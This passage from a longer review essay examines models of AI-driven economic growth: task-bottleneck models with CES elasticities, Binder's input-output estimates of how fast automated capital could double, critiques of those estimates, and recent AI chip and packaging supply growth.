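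The same formula can give small gains even for much larger changes. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labor earns a third of GDP. Making all of this labor infinitely productive would raise output by about 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. In the version of Jones's essay that Conversable Economist describes, the automated share is half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

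Jones and Tonetti mean this arithmetic only as a warm-up. It assumes that infinite software has no effect on research, and so cannot lead to better machines for other tasks. It also assumes that programmers don't move to other work. If half of all workers lost their cognitive jobs to AI and took up the remaining kinds of work, the labor available for those would double. With σ at 0.3 and no additional machinery, the formula then gives a gain of about 48 percent instead of 18. That is still a one-time gain and far from an explosion, but it shows that leaving out the movement of workers matters, and more so the further automation goes.

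### Where the freed workers go

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies to the bottleneck argument mainly by arguing that workers freed by automation can move to the tasks that still need people. If one task in twenty still needs them, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers.

The model supports him. Let machines do a share β of the tasks in unlimited quantity, so that those tasks drop out of the brackets. The whole workforce L then spreads over the remaining share, 1 − β, and each task gets L/(1−β) workers. Leaving out Z and the workers' own productivity, output is

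Y = [(1−β)·(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L·(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The exponent reflects two gains. A factor of 1/(1−β) comes from the extra workers on each remaining task, and a factor of 1/(1−β) to the power σ/(1−σ) comes from the weak links that have disappeared. In their discussion of the long run, Jones and Tonetti give only the second factor as the gain from automating 95 percent of tasks, which in effect leaves the freed workers idle. Their formula for labor productivity, elsewhere in the paper, has the full exponent.

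The difference is large. The table shows output when machines do nineteen of twenty equal tasks, as a multiple of output when people do all twenty.

| σ between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold increase thus comes from the most cautious case, in which each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. Even in that case, output growing 30 percent a year would take about eleven years to rise twentyfold, long enough to meet the definition of explosive growth that Clancy and Besiroglu adopted. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the last tasks by then.

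The table applies to today's economy if "one task in twenty" means a twentieth of the work people do now. If it means a twentieth of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, the gain is much smaller. By the chatbot's count, people now do 19 percent of all tasks, so cutting that to 5 percent would give each remaining task only 3.8 times as many workers. At σ = 0, that would sustain 30 percent growth for about five years.

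The reply also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by dividing tasks among skills. Workers can go wherever they are needed if there is a single universal skill, but not if skills are specialized. Suppose the last of the twenty tasks is surgery, and only a tenth of the freed workers can learn it. Each group of twenty workers then supplies 2.9 surgeons (the original one plus a tenth of the other nineteen) instead of twenty, and at σ = 0 output rises to 2.9 times its earlier level. Training more surgeons would help, but it takes years.

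Some tasks can only be done by a particular person. A landowner has to agree to sell, a patient has to agree to join a trial, and an inspector with legal authority has to sign. Unemployed accountants cannot sign for the inspector. The government could appoint some of them as inspectors, and the obstacle is then whether it decides to. For tasks that cannot be reassigned, the column for idle workers applies, and it shows no gain at σ = 0.

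Workers would be slow to move even into ordinary jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models workers who lose cognitive jobs and have trouble finding others, such as a software engineer who would have to become an electrician. In its extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI. Such high wages would draw people into the remaining tasks, but with that much unemployment, the move might still be far from complete after a few years.

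### Slow and fast futures

Binder's reply does not overturn Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, because workers in them do move between tasks. The simulated economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and more of it goes into research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. The weak links and the growing difficulty of finding ideas work against it.

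The March 2026 version reports results from the model under two settings. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date only marks when the model's growth runs out of control. Growth in this second setting also starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

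Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines ever take over the last tasks. If they do, growth eventually explodes, but if 3 percent of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. With the slow setting, whether a few tasks stay human forever makes almost no difference this century. Growth looks the same either way for the next 75 years, because people still have so many other tasks to hand over first.

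The forecasts have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), in the slides of a January talk, used a σ of 0.5 and found machines improving at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The February abstract put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The March version lowered σ to 0.3, reduced the 2060 figure to 13 percent, and added the computer-industry setting. A later version lowers σ again, to 0.2, yet has growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case, according to Peter McCluskey's critique on Bayesian Investor, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The very long-run forecasts changed most. Continued historical trends led to explosive growth after 178 years in the January version, but to steady growth of 19 percent a year in the March one. The forecast for the next few decades under those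 trends hardly changed.

What separates the slow future from the fast one can be read off the model. As long as capital's share stays steady, income per person grows by roughly

human improvement + x/(1−σ),

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3 and the historical x of 1.7 percent, the second term is 2.4 percent. Growth of 30 percent would need an x of nearly a fifth. McCluskey attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. By this formula he is wrong, since raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the second term only 1.6 times as large, but he is right to put his own weight on the automation rate, which has no such limit.

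McCluskey argues for a higher rate on the grounds that AI stopped being a collection of single-purpose tools about a decade ago, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could not show the effect. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay human for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and general-purpose robots to arrive around the same time. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Most of this forecast extrapolates from cognitive benchmarks to physical work. He also expects weak links after 2030, but different ones, such as energy.

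Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model itself, though he concedes that "It takes a model to beat a model". He says that an economist of ten years ago would have recognized all its parts, and that it treats every idea as helping with all tasks at once, whereas firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Firms do have an incentive to do this, since scarce tasks earn high returns, but they had it throughout the seventy years in the data and still automated less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Coey also proposes adding digital workers, which investment could multiply. In the existing model these would be machines that take over human tasks, so the proposal amounts to a higher x.

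Jones has since helped to build a model with faster automation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. This scenario also has weak links, with σ at 0.5, and assumes no advances in robotics. Faster research contributes very little to this growth, because research still needs physical tasks that AI cannot do. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of their scenarios, but the comparison with 2.5 percent in 2075 shows how much the assumed pace of automation matters. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

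There is little direct evidence on how fast tasks could be automated. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, including the fixed cost of training a system for each task, and projects that firms with 60 percent of US employment will have automated with it by 2035. Assuming none had in 2023, that is about 7 percent of the remaining employment each year, which is four times the historical rate for all tasks but well below a fifth a year. Small firms automate last because they have too little work to spread the fixed cost over. A general system that learned each job as a new employee does might avoid much of that cost.

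### Work that growth does not need

All of these models treat every task as essential, but Restrepo's does not. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while both the quantity of that work and the value of one more unit stay bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

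He then assumes that computers can do any kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these conditions machines eventually take over every bottleneck. If people alone did one of them, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and an extra unit would become so valuable that automating it would pay at any finite cost. Long-run output takes the form

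Y = A·(Q + H) + N.

Q is total computing power, H is the work of people who compete with machines, measured by the computing it saves, and N is what people produce in supplementary work. Computing and human work now add to each other, whereas before, production needed both. Output grows as fast as Q, and labor's share of income goes to zero, but wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AI.

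The last human tasks may never be automated, yet still not hold back growth. People would keep doing them because the work is worth too little to justify the computing power. This is the opposite of the weak-link view, in which the tasks left to people are highly valuable.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think Restrepo could get this result from a weaker assumption, that machines can do enough tasks for output to grow without the rest. Their stronger criticism is that the two premises might not hold. Scarce materials such as rare earths might limit output whatever computers can do, and computing power might stop growing if hardware and algorithms stop getting more efficient. They cite an estimate that for many tasks within reach of computer vision, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI estimates that the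 cost of a given level of AI performance falls much faster, 13-fold a year, but this excludes the cost of fitting a system to a particular workplace.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the first premise and argues that the bottleneck is instead the cost of having people verify what AI systems produce. If many people can learn to check the work, freed workers can move into that task, but if only a few experts can, checking limits output as surgery did above.

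Restrepo covers physical work by letting Q stand for energy as well as computing, and he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, treats cognitive and physical work separately. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines have difficulty with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, but can easily do much of what people find hard. In Bara's example, cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing grows 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those two points, labor's share of income stays near one half.

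Output in the example keeps growing at about 10 percent a year during those eighty years, but only because Bara uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which σ is 1. If σ were 0.3, output would level off soon after cognitive work was automated and stay level until robots could do the physical work. The length of that delay depends on figures that are far from realistic. Bara cites an estimate of 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computers, but the example assumes 10^22 per year and a workforce of only half a million people. With the per-second figure and three billion workers, there would be enough computing power for all physical work after roughly 50 years at Bara's growth rate, or after about eight if capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022. Neither estimate includes the time needed to build the robots.

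## How fast could factories and power plants reproduce themselves?

Robots that can do physical work have to be built in factories, which need steel, electricity and machine tools. The ceilings on output in the capital-labor formula assume that this equipment stays fixed while labor grows, but more of it can be built. If robots can build and run a machine-tool plant, that plant can make the tools for a second one, much as the idle cooks in the bakery might build another oven. Output is then limited by how quickly machines can make more machines.

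### The growth equation

Suppose that labor is free and that each dollar of capital yields q dollars' worth of goods a year after paying for materials. If the owners reinvest a share s of this output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

g = s·q − d.

Capital that grows at a continuously compounded rate of g per year doubles in 0.69/g years. For example, a group of plants worth 100 million dollars might make 70 million dollars' worth of machinery a year and lose 10 million to wear. If the owners reinvest everything, g is 0.6 and the plants double in about 14 months. If they consume four fifths of the output, g is 0.04 and doubling takes 17 years. A g of 0.6 makes capital 82 percent larger after a year. The usual standard for explosive growth, 30 percent a year, corresponds to a g of about 0.26.

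The United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces. Binder attributes this to scarce labor, since extra factories would be of little use today with nobody to staff them. Owners who could also manufacture workers would have much more reason to reinvest.

The equation treats all capital as interchangeable, but a machine shop cannot grow for long without more power plants. Suppose that making $1 worth of machines a year takes $1 of machinery and $0.10 worth of electricity. Suppose also that supplying $1 worth of electricity a year takes $5 of power plant. Ignoring wear, the machine shop alone could grow at a rate of 1 a year. But each dollar of its annual output also requires $0.50 of power plant. The economy therefore needs $1.50 of capital for every dollar of machines it makes in a year, and can grow at a rate of only 0.67 a year. Real machines depend on hundreds of industries,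 each with its own capital.

### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder calculated how fast physical capital could reproduce itself across the whole US economy. He assumed that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

Binder started with the government's input-output tables for 398 industries. Such tables, a tool the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other one, such as the value of the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder combined them with data on the equipment and buildings that industries own, and matched about 60 types of asset to the industries that make them. He also added the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms depend on, which raised the total capital stock from about 27 trillion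 dollars to 34 trillion. Equipment in these data typically wears out at 10 to 20 percent a year and buildings at 2 to 4 percent.

If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate g, their outputs must satisfy

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

Here x is the list of every industry's output. A·x is the part that industries use up as materials, D·x replaces worn-out capital, and g·B·x is the new capital they need to grow. The highest g that solves the equation is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who showed how to compute it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow this fast. In that mix, machinery would make up about 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, construction about 20 percent instead of 5 percent, and robots only 1.4 percent.

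Binder found a rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, with free labor and plants running as they do now. But most factories stand idle for much of the week. At emergency utilization, with plants running around the clock except for maintenance and other unavoidable stops, the rate is 0.85. He repeated the exercise with coarser data for other rich countries. The rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he distrusts, so the result is not peculiar to American industry.

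Four deductions follow. The table gives the growth rate at emergency utilization after each one, with the time for capital to rise tenfold.

| After deducting | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold rise (years) | Tenfold rise at current utilization (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free labor) | 0.85 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Costlier ores and fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
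| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 10 |

Capital would thus grow tenfold in about four years if people reinvested everything, and in about seven if they consumed a good part of the output. Growth in the last row is still 38 percent a year. At current utilization it would be 26 percent, just short of explosive growth.

The deduction for robots and computing is small because Binder assumes that both are cheap. In his central case, a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost nonstop. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data center, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. But humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is closer to his pessimistic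 case, where robots and computing cost ten times as much. In that case, growth before the other deductions is 0.46 instead of 0.79. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of ten thousand, so even the pessimistic case does not cover the whole range.

Construction lags matter because a half-built factory has already used up steel and machinery but produces nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple version. If output takes τ years to become working capital, and wear is left aside, the growth rate solves

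g = q·e^(−g·τ).

With q at 0.79, a lag of half a year lowers growth to 0.59, a lag of one year to 0.49, and a lag of two years to 0.37. Long lags also reduce the gain from every other improvement. With a two-year lag, doubling the machines' productivity raises the growth rate by only about 44 percent.

In the full calculation, Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders spend gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to a project that takes about a year. Most factories today take one to two years to build, and Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. The assumption therefore requires the whole economy to build about as fast as good builders do now, which seems reasonable for robot crews that work at night.

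The deduction for consumption is the least certain. Binder uses a standard model of saving, in which growth is (r − ρ)/η. Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. His results fit an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 10 percent a year. With those values, people would reinvest a little over half of what remains after wear. Nobody has seen how people save when capital can double in 14 months. They might invest nearly everything to keep up with rivals, or they might choose to spend their new wealth.

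### Ores, oil and electricity

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much copper again. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, and halving the grade doubles the rock they must dig and crush for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton in an economy ten times as large. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the main metal of a fast-growing economy, would become only slightly harder to mine. He finds that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

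Oil is a more serious problem because people burn most of it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel the economy burns in the meantime. An economy five times as large would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

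The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity from other sources. Their fuel is cheap or free, but the plants take more capital to build. Binder calculates that growth, before lags and consumption, would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, both at projected 2030 costs. The batteries would not last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would need more capital than he assumes.

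These deductions are three to four times as large as the one in the table, which only doubles the capital that mining and fuel extraction require. If lags reduce growth in the same proportion as before, an economy on nuclear power could grow at about 0.42 a year with everything reinvested, and at about 0.21 with the same saving behavior. Capital would rise tenfold in about five and a half years in the first case and about eleven in the second. The first few years could still run largely on fossil fuels, so the true figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table. In a later essay, Binder gives a similar estimate, putting doubling times without fossil fuels "closer to two years than one" at today's costs.

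Solar panels also take energy to make. According to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum essay by an engineer, a panel takes about a year to generate that much energy. An economy that ran only on solar power and used as much electricity per unit of output as today could therefore grow by at most about 100 percent a year. The two rates in the table that allow for construction lags are below that limit, at 80 percent a year if people reinvest all output and 38 percent if they consume some of it.

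### Getting onto the fast path

All these rates apply to an economy that already specializes in making machines. The United States mostly produces consumer goods and services, and it has too few machinery makers to supply an industrial boom. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to making machines would take.

A rough answer comes from imagining that investors put a share s of national output each year into a fully automated sector that grows at rate g and reinvests everything it makes. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

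T = ln(1 + g·k/s)/g

years. The United States invests about 13 percent of its output in structures, equipment and housing. If all of this went into the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1 percent did, doubling would still take only about twelve, because most of the sector's eventual size comes from its own growth.

Binder then built a more detailed model with 71 industries. A planner continually decides which industries to expand, using only the capacity that exists at the time and keeping consumption at or above today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the economy now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and each dollar of their yearly output takes 7.6 dollars of capital. Binder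 uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because everything else needs energy.

If the economy invests half its output and construction lags are half a year, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again after another 2.3. If it invests 30 percent, the two doublings take 5.3 and 3.2 years. Tearing down offices and shops to reuse their parts would save a few months at most. If later doublings took as long as the second, energy supply would rise tenfold in just under ten years with half of output invested and in nearly thirteen with 30 percent. The four to seven years in the table therefore apply only to an economy that has already shifted its mix of capital.

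The forecast's first doubling would require utilities to grow by 17 percent a year, and the second would require 35 percent a year. China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year between 2004 and 2007, so the first rate is only a little higher than what a large country has achieved.

Binder's starting conditions are generous. Robots can do every job from the first day, investors respond at once, every plant runs around the clock, and the planner never builds the wrong factory. Binder also counts only the time it takes to make a thing, not the time a buyer waits for it. In the third part of the series, for instance, a large power transformer takes three months, although utilities now wait years for one. That is correct if transformer plants grow along with everything else, but the backlog would still cause delays in the early years. However, the economy would probably have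 shifted toward robots and machinery well before AI could do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

### Two other routes to about a year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar doubling time for robots without input-output tables.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the yearly output of factories with the value of the factories. US manufacturing produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value in 2022 with 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital, so factories take about two years to produce output equal to their own value. Davidson and Hadshar argue that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labor, and that superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

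The two-year figure leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years, and wear, which would lengthen it again. It also leaves out the capital used by the factories' suppliers, and power plants need far more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

The gain from better management is the weakest step. In the third part, Binder uses official data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to problems AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management and lack of research. On these figures, bringing every plant up to the 90th percentile in those respects would raise output by roughly 12 percent rather than double it. AI might manage plants better than any human has, but we can't estimate how much better from data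 on human managers.

The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn 240,000 dollars a year. It might cost 100,000 dollars to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because robot makers would have to build new factories in a hurry instead of renting existing ones. They then halve that estimate, assuming that cheap AI replaces the engineers and managers who account for much of a robot's cost.

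This method values a robot's work at a human worker's wage, which is high because workers are scarce. The first thousand robots could earn that much, but a billion could not, since most would have no machines to work with. A short payback time shows that investors would want to build robots, but not how quickly the mines and power plants that supply them could grow. Davidson and Hadshar themselves give this method less weight.

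Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the first method. And although both estimates come to about a year, the note concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". That is closer to Binder's results for the transition than to his figure for an economy already on the fast path.

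Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up afterward, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. In the industries they looked at, output generally had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Binder's figures don't include this effect because he holds technology fixed.

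### What broad averages can hide

Binder's tables cover 398 industries, but his figures for how much capital each one needs come from only about 70 broader groups, and every industry gets the average of its group. A chip factory therefore counts as no more capital-intensive than the average electronics plant. The machines that print chips fall under machinery in general, and the most advanced ones are made outside the United States by a single company, ASML in the Netherlands.

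When a reader asked whether chips would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that chip production would be too small a share of total capital to hold back growth, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He admitted that he had not studied the matter in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

A small industry that makes an indispensable tool can hold back the whole economy if its output grows slowly, even if it accounts for only a thousandth of all spending. Binder's method rules this out by assuming that any industry can grow as fast as its suppliers can deliver materials and equipment. Chips are a plausible exception to that assumption. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that chip production would probably be the last part of AI development to be automated and would have the longest delays, because it depends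 on new factories. Even in a finished factory, one batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make.

There are two partial answers. Robots and AI systems might be able to use older kinds of chips, which more firms know how to make, though they would need more of them. And if a chip shortage only made computing more expensive, growth would continue, as in Binder's pessimistic case. His calculation is strongest for steel, machinery and buildings, which many firms in many countries can make, and weakest for products that depend on a few suppliers.

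### Old methods and unfinished robots

Some of the objections to using 2017 methods are reasons to expect faster growth. American firms chose those methods when labor was expensive, so they used a lot of machinery to save a few workers. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people per ton of steel but tied up less capital, so it would be the better choice if labor cost almost nothing. Binder applied his method to old input-output tables and found that the US Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Replacing workers with machines over that period raised output per worker but increased the time capital needs to reproduce itself.

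The third part of the series estimates what better-suited production methods could add to growth. Firms without human workers would not need most offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year in a version of the model that includes lags but not depletion or consumption. Binder also lets firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, improve their management, use more labor per machine, and return to older methods for some of the 97 goods he could compare across decades. The economy could double every four to eight months, depending on which changes he includes.

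The savings on offices are believable, but the other gains are much less certain. The limits on how much cheaper builders could make each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements. The gain from using more labor comes from the CES formula and an elasticity of substitution that economists measured for small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a drop of more than 90 percent in the cost of labor. These results make it hard to argue that assuming 2017 methods exaggerates the speed of growth, but they don't reliably estimate how much faster growth could be.

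Robots also cannot yet do the work. Binder argues that the obstacle has been control, not hardware. Remote-controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them, so a machine under skilled control can do skilled physical work. He expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to control such machines too. This makes capable robots plausible, but the examples involve a few expensive machines, each controlled by a person, and do not show that cheap robots could work for years on a building site without frequent repair.

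Davidson and Hadshar think that output could rise a good deal before robots are ready. Workers might wear cameras and earphones through which an AI system advised them from moment to moment. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and that people who lost office jobs would move into manual work and double the number of manual workers. They multiply these gains and round the result to a tenfold increase. But doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output only 1.4 to 1.5 times at the elasticities economists have measured. The evidence on plants discussed earlier also casts doubt on the threefold gain from better organization. AI-directed workers could help build the first robot factories, but they probably could not raise output tenfold.

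If robots can eventually do most jobs but not all, the outcome depends on whether the workers they free up can do the remaining jobs, as in the task models.

### Diminishing returns

Samuel Hammond made a more general objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to the review by Erdil and Besiroglu and to an earlier report by Davidson. Once AI replaces labor, output in their models depends only on things that investment can multiply. In the simplest case it is

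Y = A·K^α,

where K includes both machines and AI workers. If α is exactly 1, doubling K doubles output, and the economy can grow at a constant rate forever. If α is even slightly below 1, each addition to K yields less than the one before, and growth gradually fades. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of putting α at or above 1, and regards diminishing returns as close to a law of economics. He points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of guest workers has made each additional one worth very little.

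The usual defense of an α of 1 is the replication argument, which Clancy and Besiroglu set out in their debate. A firm that builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines, workers and materials, should get the same output again. Returns diminish when some inputs grow and others do not, as in Qatar, which brought in workers much faster than it could add other inputs. In Binder's economy, machines and workers grow together, and the input-output tables provide an estimate of how much each round of reinvestment yields.

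Hammond also relies on evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Economists have estimated that US research productivity halves every 13 years. This evidence weakens forecasts in which AI researchers keep growth accelerating, but it doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas.

However, nobody can copy land, ore deposits or sunlight. Binder's capital data cover buildings and equipment but not land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. If land use rose in step with capital, the economy would reach that limit in about eight years at a growth rate of 0.59, or about fourteen at 0.32. So α must be below 1, and Hammond is right that growth would eventually slow.

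How soon growth would slow depends on how much these fixed inputs matter. Suppose they earn 5 percent of income, so that α is 0.95. Ignoring wear, the formula gives a growth rate that starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.53 after capital has risen tenfold, which takes 4.1 years instead of 3.9. If fixed inputs earn 20 percent of income, the rate falls to 0.37 and the tenfold rise takes five years. Whether α is exactly 1 or slightly less therefore determines whether growth can last forever, but makes little difference to the first tenfold rise. The formula assumes that firms can substitute for land and minerals fairly easily. If they cannot, growth would slow sooner.

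Hammond himself expects a dramatic but temporary acceleration, and he finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting long. One reason is diminishing returns. He also doubts that present institutions could survive such rapid growth, and he asks who would buy the output. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty cities.

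Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a good answer for the first tenfold rise, if people outside rich countries can afford the goods. Beyond that, growth would depend on new wants, or on projects such as arms races that have no natural limit.

Hammond's point about value is harder to dismiss. He notes that a planet made of diamond would be worth little once people could reach it, because diamonds would then be as cheap as sand. Binder measures tons and kilowatt-hours and deliberately does not convert them into GDP, which most definitions of explosive growth use. If steel and machines became cheap as they became plentiful, their share of GDP would shrink, as in Baumol's model. Factories and power plants could then double every two years while GDP growth stayed well below 30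 percent a year.

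## How fast has physical supply grown when demand surged?

Binder's growth rates are for an economy that has never existed. The closest real evidence comes from industries where demand suddenly far exceeded supply, and AI is the largest current case. Producers in these industries can expand by building new plants and machines or by diverting capacity from other products. Diversion is faster, but it stops when there is no capacity left to divert, and it can't help every industry at once because each would need to take capacity from the others.

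### AI chips since 2022

The 3.3-fold annual growth mentioned at the start is for the world's total AI computing capacity, including chips sold years ago. In a newer estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the capacity that makers add each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Total capacity still tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to the same rate.

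Only part of this growth came from more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 221,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2022 and about 1.07 million in the same quarter of 2024. The number of chips grew nearly fivefold, while their combined computing power grew elevenfold. Per year, the number of chips rose 2.2-fold and the computing power of the average chip rose 1.5-fold. The improvement per chip is largely the work of chip designers, an example of cognitive labor raising the ceiling on output in the CES formula by getting more out of the same factories. But the better chips also need more electricity: Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and the older A100 draws 400. As a result, the chips shipped in a quarter needed about seven times as much electric power in 2024 as in 2022.

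An AI chip has three main inputs that only a few companies can make: the logic die, which is the piece of silicon that does the calculating; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

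AI companies could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they were already taking nearly all the packaging and memory, so any further growth in those two required new production lines. The supply of logic dies that can be diverted is limited too. If AI chips needed twice as much advanced silicon every year and total production stayed flat, they would use all of it after about three years. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, total production rose by about 30 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, diversion would last about five years.

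There are signs that the easy part of the diversion is already over. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), executives reported that revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, had risen 20 percent in three months, while smartphone revenue had fallen 4 percent. TSMC was also converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the gap between demand and supply very big.

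### Packaging, memory and chip factories

Chip packaging shows how quickly a manufacturer can add capacity when packaging is the main bottleneck. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates of how many wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) TSMC could package each month. The table uses the midpoint of each range of estimates.

| End of year | Wafers a month | Increase over the year | Growth |
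|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 23,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 32,500 | 1.9-fold |
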